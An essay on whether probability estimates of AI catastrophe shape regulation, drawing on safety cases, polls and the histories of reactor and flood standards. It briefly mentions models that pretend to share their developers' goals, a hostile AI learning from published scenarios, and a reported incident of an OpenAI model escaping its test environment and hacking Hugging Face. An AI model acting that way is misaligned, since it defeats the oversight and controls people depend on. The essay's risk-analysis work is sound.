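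To add up the probabilities of separate outcomes, an analyst has to describe each one well enough to tell it from the others. Drug regulators can do this. Doctors know what liver damage looks like, for example, so the main question is how often a new drug causes it. But medicine needed more than a century to develop the vocabulary, tests and reporting systems that such counting requires. People also tend to assume that the worst thing that has happened is the worst that can happen, which the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem.

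This objection is serious for any calculation that adds up scenarios, but weaker for p(doom). Humanity either goes extinct or it doesn't, and those two outcomes cover every disaster, including those nobody has imagined. Alexander similarly sorts the outcomes of an unknown process into two bins and gives each a probability. Without a list of scenarios, though, a forecaster can't show how she reached her number or check whether she forgot a major danger.

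Carpenter and colleagues want to build the list one story at a time. Their model is an exercise from the American government's terrorism insurance programme, in which insurers estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. In one, a car bomb explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, and the wind carries radioactive caesium about 10 kilometres to the northeast. For AI, the process would run as follows:

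1. An agency, which could be a government body, an insurer or a non-profit, writes a detailed account of a catastrophe. In one example, a terrorist makes a nerve agent with an AI system's help and exposes 5,000 passengers on the New York subway.
2. Underwriters, who price risks for insurers, estimate how likely the event is and how much damage it would do.
3. Meanwhile, they update their estimates for the kinds of disaster that have already happened.
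4. The agency combines the estimates into a figure for all the risks that people have observed or imagined.
5. It publishes the story and the estimates, then writes another story.

If an event happens λ times a year on average and causes an average loss of ξ, its expected yearly loss is λ × ξ. An analyst who doesn't write scenarios might still think of the event, with some probability π, so on average the analyst's estimate is too low by

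(1 − π) × λ × ξ

A catastrophe with a 1% chance of happening each year and a cost of $500 billion has an expected loss of $5 billion a year. If analysts have a 20% chance of thinking of it, they underestimate the total expected loss by $4 billion a year on average.

The advantage of writing scenarios follows almost directly from the model's assumptions, which are that the underwriters' estimates are the standard and that their errors about losses average out to zero. Carpenter and colleagues do find that estimates from overly anxious underwriters could lead a regulator to delay AI for no good reason. As a safeguard, they have separate people write the scenarios and assess them, so that sceptical underwriters can give a frightening scenario a very low probability.

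It is a sensible safeguard, but it may not be enough. Each added detail makes a story less likely to come true exactly as written, but psychologists have found that it often makes the story seem more likely. The probability that a bomb explodes on one particular corner at 11 a.m. is practically zero, so underwriters have to price a wider class of similar attacks. Deciding how wide that class should be is the reference class problem again. The Atlanta exercise doesn't help to solve it, because it asks insurers how much they would lose if the bomb went off, not how likely that is. In September 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* still found few methods for assigning probabilities to AI scenarios, although the scenarios themselves had become quite sophisticated.

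Publishing the stories could also help terrorists, and might even help a hostile AI system, which could learn what people were prepared for and do something else. Carpenter and colleagues accept that some scenarios should stay secret, but then outsiders can't check the estimates.

Legislators would probably remember a subway attack better than a percentage, and a story can show them where to intervene. In the nerve agent example, a suspicious request to an AI system could prompt security agencies to check laboratories for missing materials. But a legislature that had just heard this story might tighten laboratory security and do nothing about loss of control. Carpenter and colleagues also warn against a naive rule that lets a single story about the end of the world justify the strictest possible regulation. Officials could reach that conclusion by treating the loss in the story as infinite,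 because it would then outweigh every benefit of AI, however unlikely the story was.

### Arguing that a particular system is safe

Engineers in dangerous industries also have to deal with very large losses, and in Britain they often use a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain introduced safety cases for nuclear power in 1965 and now also requires them for offshore oil and gas installations. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have adopted the idea in their safety frameworks, alongside capability thresholds that trigger stricter safeguards, and the UK's AI Security Institute is researching it.

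*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) sketches a safety case for a frontier AI model. The main claim is that the system will not lead to a catastrophe, and it is supported by claims about particular dangers, such as a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals or one that helps people make weapons of mass destruction. For each danger, the developer explains what it did during training, at release and afterwards, and attaches the evidence. A critic can then attack one step of the argument, which is much harder to do with an expert's estimate of a 10% chance of catastrophe.

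Safety engineers still define risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Feakins and colleagues point out that this causes a problem if an AI system has even a negligible chance of ending humanity, because the severity then appears to be infinite. A 10% chance and a one in a billion chance give the same result when multiplied by infinity, so a company that cut the probability from 10% to one in a billion would seem not to have reduced the risk at all.

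They propose a principle from British safety regulation, which requires the people responsible for a risk to make it "as low as reasonably practicable". Those people must keep reducing the risk until the cost of the next improvement would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. They can then go ahead with the remaining risk.

The principle doesn't solve the problem of infinite severity, because it works only if the loss is finite. If extinction were infinitely bad, even the smallest reduction in its probability would be infinitely valuable, no cost would be disproportionate, and the company could never stop spending. The lives of all Americans are worth about $4.8 quadrillion at the US Department of Transportation's valuation, so a safeguard that cut the chance of extinction by one in a million would be worth $4.8 billion. If "grossly disproportionate" meant ten times the benefit, a company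 would have to pay up to $48 billion for it. To calculate this, the company has to estimate how much the safeguard lowers the probability of extinction, which is the kind of number that safety cases seemed to avoid.

The principle also doesn't limit how large the remaining risk may be. If a developer had a 10% chance of losing control and no affordable way to lower it, 10% would be as low as reasonably practicable. British regulators deal with this by also setting an upper limit on risk, itself expressed as a probability, above which an activity can't go ahead whatever the cost of making it safer.

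Safety cases can also become a formality. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but the official review found that the people who prepared it had assumed the plane was safe and treated the job as box-ticking. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, worries that safety cases would make AI companies reason worse about risk, and would prefer the companies to concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence from the start of development. They think AI researchers have mostly copied the final document and done too little of the work that should come before it. The case for an aircraft's safety rests on how engineers designed it, as well as on tests in which it didn't crash.

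A safety case is too long for most legislators to read, and it won't alarm anybody who isn't already worried. It is more useful after a legislature has decided to regulate, because a law can require a safety case without specifying p(doom). Anyone who prefers probabilities can ask how likely the safety case is to be wrong, and a company that calls its system "acceptably safe" should be able to answer.

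### A warning without numbers

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* of May 2023 is a single sentence that puts extinction from AI alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Narayanan and Kapoor admire its bluntness. More than 350 people who work on AI signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. WRAL TechWire (2023) credits the idea for the statement to David Krueger, then an AI professor at Cambridge.

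The sentence was deliberately short because Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, wanted to unite experts who disagreed about particular risks and remedies, according to *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). He said that listing 30 possible measures "dilutes the message". Including a probability would also have made it harder to unite experts, whose estimates range from far below 1% to nearly 100%. Two months earlier, an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the largest AI models had drawn more than 1,000 signatures, but few from the leading AI companies. The letter and the statement are not fully comparable, because a pause would have cost those companies money, while the statement asked nothing specific of them.

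People can also understand the comparison with nuclear war without interpreting a probability. They already know that governments take nuclear war seriously, so they can infer how much attention AI deserves.

The statement seems to have won some attention. *AI 14 A Very Good Sentence*, an issue of a weekly newsletter, reports that nobody laughed this time when somebody raised the question at the White House. One signatory, commenting on *Statement on AI Extinction Signed by AGI Labs Top Academics*, describes showing the text to government officials and credits it with making extinction from AI a respectable subject. Signatories are not neutral judges of their own statement. The officials also saw a selection of famous names on the same slide, which may have impressed them more than the wording did.

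Some people reject the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. In a survey by Rethink Priorities, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 59% of Americans agreed with the statement. Among those who disagreed, many thought other threats were more urgent, and 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that warnings about extinction, with or without numbers, won't build the public movement that regulation needs.

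The statement is easy for a legislator to read but difficult to act on. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that the statement didn't explain what the risks were, how to reduce them or who should be responsible. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both sign it. In Jones's model of government spending, with his other assumptions unchanged, the first person would spend nothing on reducing the risk and the second would spend a large share of national income. A legislator setting a budget would still have to ask the signatories for their estimates.

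## Whether numbers change public opinion and support for regulation

Campaigners hope that voters as well as legislators will hear a probability of AI catastrophe, and that voters will then demand regulation. For that to happen, voters would have to believe the number, worry more because of it, and support particular laws because of that worry.

Researchers could test whether numbers change support for regulation by giving people the same warning about AI, adding a probability to randomly chosen copies, and asking which policies they support. They could also vary the size of the probability. Nobody appears to have published either experiment, so there is no direct evidence that a number adds anything to a warning in words.

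Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run. Suppose 60% of people who read the warning in words support a law, and a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3 percentage points. With the usual 5% standard for statistical significance, the number of people each group needs is

n ≈ 2 × 7.84 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.03² ≈ 4,200

where 7.84 follows from the 80% and the 5%. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) recruited 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy for an experiment on AI, automation and politics, which would be more than enough for two groups.

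### Which warnings persuade people

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in which 10,800 people read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias, which still worried them more. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that governments could still neglect present harms if talk of extinction shaped their agendas and funding. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments compared different kinds of danger, so they can't show whether adding a percentage would have made the headlines more alarming.

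AI Impacts, which also polls AI researchers, ran a less formal test that did include a number. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports that in the main round of the survey, 500 Americans estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven arguments, and then estimated it again. The average estimate rose by only about 1.3%, and 65% of people didn't change theirs.

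The argument from expert opinion did worst. According to a comment under the post, the argument was that experts give extinction a substantial probability, with 5% as an example. The commenter suspected that the 5% figure had lowered respondents' estimates, because initial estimates across the survey had a median of 11% and an average of 24%.

This explanation is plausible, and it would count against the view that expert probabilities alarm the public, but the evidence for it is thin. Only about 45 people would have read each argument if the survey divided them evenly, and nobody read a version of the expert argument without the 5% figure. The answers were also very noisy. Of the eleven arguments, the third most compelling to respondents was a dummy that claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

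In an earlier round, where each argument came with counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. That group was also tiny, but the round was closer to real politics, where a senator who cites 10% will soon hear from someone who rejects the number.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* examined which warnings about AI make people want to act. In October 2025 the researchers, most of whom work for groups that want the public to mobilise over AI, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes. Each person saw four messages at a time and picked the ones most and least likely to make them do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst.

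The researchers explain this by saying that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay more attention to dangers that resemble something in their own lives. Their data can't show whether any of these explanations is right. The method also only ranks messages against one another, so a message could come last and still persuade many people. With three messages per theme, one clumsy sentence can sharply lower a theme's average, as happened with mental health.

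Focus groups in the summer of 2026 suggest that an actual event may persuade people more than a warning from a famous person. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of sessions in which conservatives and liberals registered their reactions to a script arguing for safety rules. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

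By the second round in August, the script described how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that warnings of catastrophic risks no longer seemed like scaremongering to them. The script had also changed in other ways, and focus groups are too small and unrepresentative to measure how much opinion changed. Still, the conservatives' reaction in July is evidence against the hope that people would treat a large risk estimate from an AI company as an admission. People who distrust the company may see it as advertising or as an attempt to shut out competitors.

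In the first round, participants backed all six policies they heard about, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. This counts even more against the theory that fear builds support. The policies included government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" for emergencies. Conservatives distrusted "more regulation" in general but accepted specific measures. If the same is true of voters at large, campaigners for incident reporting don't need to convince them of any particular probability of catastrophe.

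### An evening at Harvard

The clearest recorded shift in people's probability estimates comes from the Harvard book talk that Kestin and Soares studied in March 2026. Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

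About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the same survey before and after. Their mean estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Agreement that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, a net gain of about two people. The share who strongly agreed rose more, from 73% to 85%.

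Most respondents (54 of 89) chose the same probability range both times. Of the 35 who changed, 29 chose a higher range. There were seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and Kestin and Soares used the middle of each to calculate the average, so moving from 40–60% to the next range counted as a 20-point increase. The 6-point average change therefore came from a minority whose estimates moved a long way.

Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, for an average rise of 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. Many legislators are probably closer to the newcomers in their knowledge of the subject, and so are some specialists. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that many AI experts have had little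 exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety.

The study can't show how a typical voter would respond. People who choose to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are unusually interested in its argument and may be unusually ready to accept it. In a 2023 national poll, 70% of voters agreed with the statement about a global priority, compared with 93% of this audience before the talk. The matched results also leave out half of the attendees, and those who stayed to answer again may have liked the talk more than those who didn't.

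There was also no control group. Some of the 89 people would have changed their answers anyway, just as people in the AI Impacts survey changed theirs after reading about music. Others may have felt they ought to give a higher number after an hour with a speaker who had argued for one, although their answers were anonymous. A fair comparison would need similar people who answered twice without hearing the talk, or who heard a different talk.

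Even a perfect control group wouldn't isolate the effect of a probability, because the audience heard any numbers along with arguments, objections and replies. To measure the numbers' effect, Soares would have to give the same talk to two randomly chosen audiences and leave the probabilities out of one. Kestin and Soares show that an hour of argument can raise the probability people report, but the theory about political will is that a reported probability can change what people want.

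### The 97% message

Climate researchers have done the controlled experiments that are missing for AI, testing the message that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. Most people underestimate this agreement. According to the "gateway belief" theory, correcting the mistake leads them to accept that climate change is real and caused by humans, then to worry about it, and then to support action.

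In 2019 Sander van der Linden and colleagues published a study that tested a message about the scientific consensus on climate change with 6,301 Americans. People who read the message raised their estimates of scientific agreement considerably. Their own beliefs and worry shifted much less, and their support for action rose only indirectly, through those shifts.

A larger test by Bojana Većkalov and colleagues, published in 2024, covered 10,527 people in 27 countries. It measured effects in standard deviations, which show how far a message moves a typical person relative to the normal spread of opinion:

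| Outcome | Effect of the 97% message | Where it moves someone who starts at the 50th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived agreement among scientists | 0.47 | 68th percentile |
| Belief that climate change is real and caused by humans | 0.06 to 0.10 | 52nd to 54th |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 | 52nd |
| Support for public action | No direct effect | No clear change |

The effect on worry was so small that it could have been due to chance. Većkalov and colleagues also tried a longer message, which added that 88% of climate scientists consider climate change a crisis, but it worked no better than the original. Both messages had more effect on people who hadn't heard them before, including people on the political right and those who trusted climate scientists less.

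The 97% message is therefore good at correcting mistaken beliefs about what scientists think, but most of its effect is lost in the several steps between those beliefs and support for policy. Seeing the message once in a survey is a weak influence, and hearing it for years from trusted people might do more. But a single news story about a p(doom) is also a weak influence.

AI campaigners also have a harder message to convey. The 97% is the share of scientists who accept a finding, not the probability of a disaster, and AI researchers have no comparable agreement. Based on the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, a campaigner could honestly say that roughly 40% to 50% of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction or something comparably bad, but listeners would notice that the other half or more do not. The call for a ban that Tegmark defended against Ball resembles the 97% message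 more than a probability does.

Consensus messages about AI have been more positive so far. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) tested messages about scientists' agreement on beneficial uses.

Those messages worked partly by changing people's beliefs and partly by giving them hope, which a warning about extinction can't give them much of. Hope mattered more among people who thought scientists work well together.

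### Ranges and dread

An honest statement about AI risk would include a range, but officials often fear that admitting uncertainty will reduce the public's trust in them. In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published five experiments that tested this concern with 5,780 people, including one experiment on the BBC News website. People read facts such as unemployment figures, with or without a statement of their uncertainty. A numerical range made people see the figure as less certain but barely reduced their trust in it or in its source. Vague words about uncertainty reduced trust more.

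This is encouraging for experts who would rather say "between 1% and 20%" than "10%", but those experiments used fairly narrow ranges for quantities that statisticians had measured. A reader who learns that experts' answers range from near 0% to near 100% may reasonably conclude that nobody knows. Experiments on security professionals, who became no more reckless when they saw numbers, don't resolve this either, because they were judging military operations.

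Another problem is that people may give little weight to the size of a probability. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this probability neglect, and it seems to be worst when the outcome is vivid and frightening. In an experiment that Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee reported in 2001, people said how much they would pay to avoid an imaginary loss of $20 or an imaginary electric shock. The median person would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing the money and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. For the shock, the median amount rose by less than half, from $7 to $10, even though the chance was 99 times as high.

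If voters react to extinction as those people did to the shock, a 1% estimate would frighten them about as much as a 10% estimate, and campaigners could stop arguing over the exact figure. But campaigners would also struggle to win support for a policy that cut the risk from 10% to 5%, because voters would feel nearly as frightened afterward. Voters might prefer a ban, which promises to remove the danger.

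But it isn't clear that extinction frightens people in this way. An electric shock is easy to imagine, while the end of humanity may be too abstract to produce much feeling.

### What the public already believes

SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 1,770 Americans in which 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. Yet 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. People can believe without contradiction that a technology is useful now and deadly later, but many of the 53% may only have been expressing a general unease.

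No single figure can represent what the public believes about AI risk, because survey answers depend heavily on the time span and also on the answer format. In 2023 Rethink Priorities estimated that 9% of Americans thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. The Forecasting Research Institute found the effect of format when it asked college graduates to answer in the form "1 in X".

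Voters seem to be more worried about AI than experts. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 400 registered voters and 120 AI experts about 18 dangers. Voters rated the dangers as more likely and more harmful than experts did, and more of them wanted to slow AI down. Both groups thought existential disasters were much less likely than economic or ethical problems.

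An expert's number could therefore reassure people who had assumed a higher risk. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is close to the 11% median in the AI Impacts survey, but his estimate covered only a decade and the survey set no deadline, so many people would still have found his alarming. They may also have been more surprised that someone at an AI company believed it than by the number.

Pollsters could ask people for the highest chance of extinction they would accept, the question behind Scott Aaronson's "Faust parameter" of 2%. The September 2026 polls offer only indirect evidence of this, from questions about trade-offs. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if they slowed development. In response to another question, 30% wanted the companies to stop building powerful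 systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down.

Some people evidently accept a risk that they consider real. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) describes a Politico poll of 2,064 Americans in which 17% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. These groups add up to 63%, but only 48% of the sample wanted to pause development, so at least 15% saw a moderate risk or worse and didn't favour a pause. "Moderate" has the same weakness as Sherman Kent's "serious possibility", because one person may take it to mean 5% and another 40%.

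Competition with China is one reason Americans accept the risk of AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few Americans wanted to stop AI completely, because most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China and many hoped for medical discoveries. Opinion was similar abroad. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* ("Panic about artificial intelligence is spreading globally") reports that in six Western countries, support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain.

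### Polls before and after September 2026

Polls from before and after September 2026 offer no sign that Hubinger's number sharply changed public opinion. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% of Americans held this view in February. In May, the share was 71% in a poll by YouGov (2026). It was 64% in an AP-NORC poll released in October, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The polls used different questions and answer options, so the lower October figure doesn't establish that concern fell.

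Comparisons between polls by the same pollster are more reliable. Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 39% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August. The September poll sampled 1,277 people, and if the August sample was about as large, chance alone could produce a difference of almost 4 points.

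In the same Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed reports that AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight. Even if all of the 3-point rise was real, it could have come from those calls, Coxon's resignation or the hacking incident as easily as from Hubinger's probability.

Concern had also been high for years, which left less room for it to grow. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) describes a July 2023 poll for a think tank that favours caution, in which 72% of voters preferred to slow AI down and only 8% to speed it up. About three in four thought AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. That same year, Rethink Priorities estimated that 51% would support a pause on some kinds of AI development, slightly more than the 48% in Politico's poll three years later.

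Worry about AI has grown gradually. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI in December 2025, 7 points more than two years earlier. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, up from 50% a year earlier. The September warnings may have made worried people care more without changing their answers, and these polls would not show that.

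### From worry to votes

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found that Americans surveyed in 2023 were more likely to support regulating AI if they saw it as risky. This held for both slowing AI development and banning advanced systems. Support for regulation was also higher among people who trusted the government and lower among people who trusted AI companies.

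In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of imaginary regulations. Changing a proposal's aim from innovation to safety made people 12 percentage points more likely to choose it, about four times the effect of replacing company self-regulation with government control. People who thought AI was risky cared more about safety.

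Lundgren and Tallberg randomly varied the regulations, but not people's fear of AI. Someone who dislikes big technology companies may both fear AI and want to regulate it, and hearing a new probability of catastrophe would change neither attitude. In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) found that support for legal requirements in Germany depended strongly on people's politics and on whether they thought existing policy was adequate.

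Poll respondents also give up nothing by expressing support. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, a report on the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence warning, cautions that people who agree with the warning may not support policies that would act on it. It adds that people may also back a useful measure without ranking AI alongside pandemics.

An issue usually affects an election only if voters care about it more than about other issues. When the Existential Risk Observatory asked Americans to name the three likeliest causes of human extinction, only about 7% mentioned AI, as Rethink Priorities reports. In the Netherlands, 11% did. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025 and found that AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. These surveys predate the events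 of September 2026, so AI may rank higher now.

In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers. A truck driver from Minnesota told reporters that his main concern was losing his job. Few people thought either party was better at handling AI, so voters had little reason to switch their vote over it in the midterm elections.

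Voters also disagree about who should oversee AI. In the Fox News poll, 8 in 10 voters wanted a careful approach, but only 24% wanted Congress to oversee AI, while 28% preferred the technology industry and 26% the states.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* points out that elites and institutions mostly decide what happens on issues that voters don't prioritize. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high incomes, advanced education and professional or managerial jobs gave safety less weight relative to innovation than everyone else did. A probability of catastrophe could therefore alarm the public without alarming the people closest to power.

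## How risk probabilities shaped rules for reactors, floods and asteroids

Officials in other fields have worked with probabilities of disaster for decades. American regulators judge nuclear reactors partly by the chance that the core melts. Dutch law requires dikes to withstand floods of a specified probability, and astronomers warn the United Nations when an asteroid's chance of hitting Earth passes 1%. For reactors and dikes, governments had the numbers for years but set their standards only after a disaster, so these two cases are not good evidence that probabilities of AI catastrophe could build political will.

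### Reactors

American law has required "adequate protection" from nuclear accidents since 1954 but has never defined it. Early regulators had too little operating experience to calculate probabilities, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. Instead, they assumed that certain severe accidents would happen and made companies design plants to cope with them.

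In 1972 the NRC's predecessor began the Reactor Safety Study, also called WASH-1400, to help Congress decide whether to extend a law that limits how much the nuclear industry must pay after an accident. The government had already chosen nuclear power, so it wanted the risk estimate only for a decision about insurance.

The study combined two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a mishap, such as a burst pipe, and branches at each safety system depending on whether it works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and traces it back to the pumps, valves and human errors that could cause it. Pumps and valves fail often enough for engineers to keep records, which they can use to work out the probability of an accident that has never happened.

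Multiplying failure probabilities understates the risk when failures share a cause. If two backup pumps each fail independently once in 100 attempts, both fail together once in 10,000. But if a fire or a careless repair also disables both pumps once in 1,000 attempts, they fail together about 11 times in 10,000.

When the NRC published the study in October 1975, it said in its press release that someone living near a plant had a one in five billion chance a year of dying in a reactor accident. Congressman Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee on interior affairs, had misgivings about the study, especially its summary. The NRC asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study.

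Lewis's group reported in September 1978 that it could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. It was confident only that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty, partly because there was little data and nobody could quantify failures with a shared cause. Lewis told the NRC that the summary did not summarise the study at all, and that its purpose was to tell the public that reactors were safe.

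On 18 January 1979 the NRC accepted the criticism. In a statement its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979), it withdrew its support for the summary and said it no longer considered the estimate of overall risk reliable. But it also wanted its staff to use the study's methods more widely. Staff could use them to compare two designs or rank the most likely causes of an accident, as long as the probabilities were not the main basis for a decision.

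This compromise was sensible and could work for AI too. If missing data make every risk estimate three times too low, the safer of two designs still looks safer, but the public believes both are three times as safe as they are.

The reassuring number was now a problem for the industry. The following week, on the television programme *Nuclear Reactors* from The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, the presenter said the withdrawal had given opponents of nuclear energy a psychological boost, just as the Carter administration was trying to speed up approval of new plants.

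Ten weeks after the NRC's statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. In May 1979 the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety recommended numerical safety goals. In 1976 the committee had already suggested a limit of one serious accident per million years of reactor operation, and regulatory staff had suggested a similar limit in 1973. But after the accident, a presidential commission and the NRC's own inquiry both told the agency to explain how safe a reactor had to be, and the NRC made a safety goal policy part of its Three Mile Island action plan.

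The NRC took seven years to settle the policy. In its 1980 proposal, the advisory committee treated the choice of limits as mainly a social and political task. It suggested pairs of numbers, one for the level of risk that no reactor could exceed and a lower one to aim for.

In 1982 the NRC proposed that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people nearby already face. If that risk is 5 in 10,000 a year, a reactor could add at most 5 in 10 million. The NRC proposed the same 0.1% limit for cancer deaths. It also proposed that the chance of a large core melt should normally be below one in 10,000 per reactor per year, which for 100 reactors means no more than one melt per century on average. It then tested a revised version of these goals for two years, during which staff could not use them to license plants.

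The American figure of one in 10,000 for core damage has less force than a legal limit, though people often cite it as one. The final policy of 1986 contained no numerical goal for core damage, according to NRC (1997), and the advisory committee proposed one in 10,000 as a subsidiary objective the following year. In 2000 the commission refused to make it a fundamental goal, as one of the committee's members recalled at an NRC meeting.

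Before Three Mile Island, the government had used a probability mainly to reassure people. The accident persuaded the NRC to adopt numerical goals, which the agency could do fairly quickly because engineers already had a method and a set of proposals.

### Dikes

Dutch engineers also had good statistics before their disaster. They had traditionally built dikes to withstand the highest flood on record. In 1939 the engineer P. J. Wemelsfelder examined fifty years of high tides at Hook of Holland, near Rotterdam, and found that each extra centimetre of height made a tide rarer by the same proportion. Van Dantzig (1956), in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*, gives a later version of the relation:

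h = 2.03 − 0.75 × log₁₀(p)

Here *p* is the chance that the sea rises above a height of *h* metres in a given year. Each additional 75 centimetres of height makes such a tide ten times rarer, and the height with a one in 10,000 chance of being exceeded in a year is about 5 metres. The line has no maximum height, so no dike can be completely safe.

The engineer Johan van Veen had warned for years that the dikes were too low, but the government was busy with the war and then with reconstruction. According to Watersnoodmuseum's *The history of the Delta Works*, he and a government commission recommended new dams in a report that came out two days before the flood.

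On the night of 31 January 1953 the sea broke through Dutch dikes and drowned 1,836 people. The government quickly appointed the Delta Commission to prevent another flood like it. In October one of the commission's advisers asked the Mathematical Centre in Amsterdam how high the dikes should be, and the mathematicians had a provisional answer by December.

Something similar had happened a generation earlier. In 1901 the minister Cornelis Lely gave parliament a cost-benefit analysis for damming the Zuiderzee, a large inlet of the North Sea. Parliament did not approve the dam until 1918, two years after a storm surge killed 51 people and during a war that had made new farmland attractive.

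Van Dantzig, who led the mathematicians' work, treated the dikes as an insurance problem. Raising a dike by *X* metres costs a fixed sum plus *k* per metre. It lowers the yearly chance of a flood from *p*₀ to *p*₀e^(−αX), where α describes how quickly higher tides become rarer. If a flood destroys property worth *V*, the fund needed to pay for all future floods is

L = p₀ × e^(−αX) × V / r

where *r* is the interest rate minus the rate at which the property grows in value. The total cost is lowest when another centimetre of dike costs exactly as much as it saves, which gives

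X = (1/α) × ln(α × p₀ × V / (r × k))

Van Dantzig's most cautious values were α = 2.6, *p*₀ = 0.0038, *V* = 10 billion guilders, *r* = 2% and *k* = 42 million guilders. With these, *X* is 1.83 metres, which would raise a dike from 4.25 metres to about 6.1 and cut the chance of a flood to one in 31,000 a year. Allowing for sinking land and loss of life brought the height to 6.73 metres. Van Dantzig thought it too pessimistic to assume the worst about everything at once, and considered about 6 metres safe enough.

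Several of the values were little better than guesses, but because of the logarithm, errors in them change the answer surprisingly little. Doubling the value of the property adds only 27 centimetres to the height, and a tenfold error in the probability of a flood changes it by less than 90 centimetres. In Jones's model, by contrast, the best amount to spend on AI safety depends heavily on the assumed risk.

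The mathematicians could not settle how much a life was worth. Any sum that seemed reasonable barely raised the dikes, which Van Dantzig called "unacceptable emotionally". He suggested multiplying the value of the property by a more or less arbitrary factor to cover deaths and social disruption, and argued that the authorities, not scientists, should choose the factor.

Dutch politicians chose less flood protection than the calculated optimum. TU Delft's *Optimization Example* puts the optimum at an annual chance of one in 125,000, but they required dikes in South Holland to withstand water levels with an annual chance of one in 10,000. At Hook of Holland, the two levels differ by about 80 centimetres. Politicians later accepted one in 1,250 along the rivers, and parliament wrote these standards into law.

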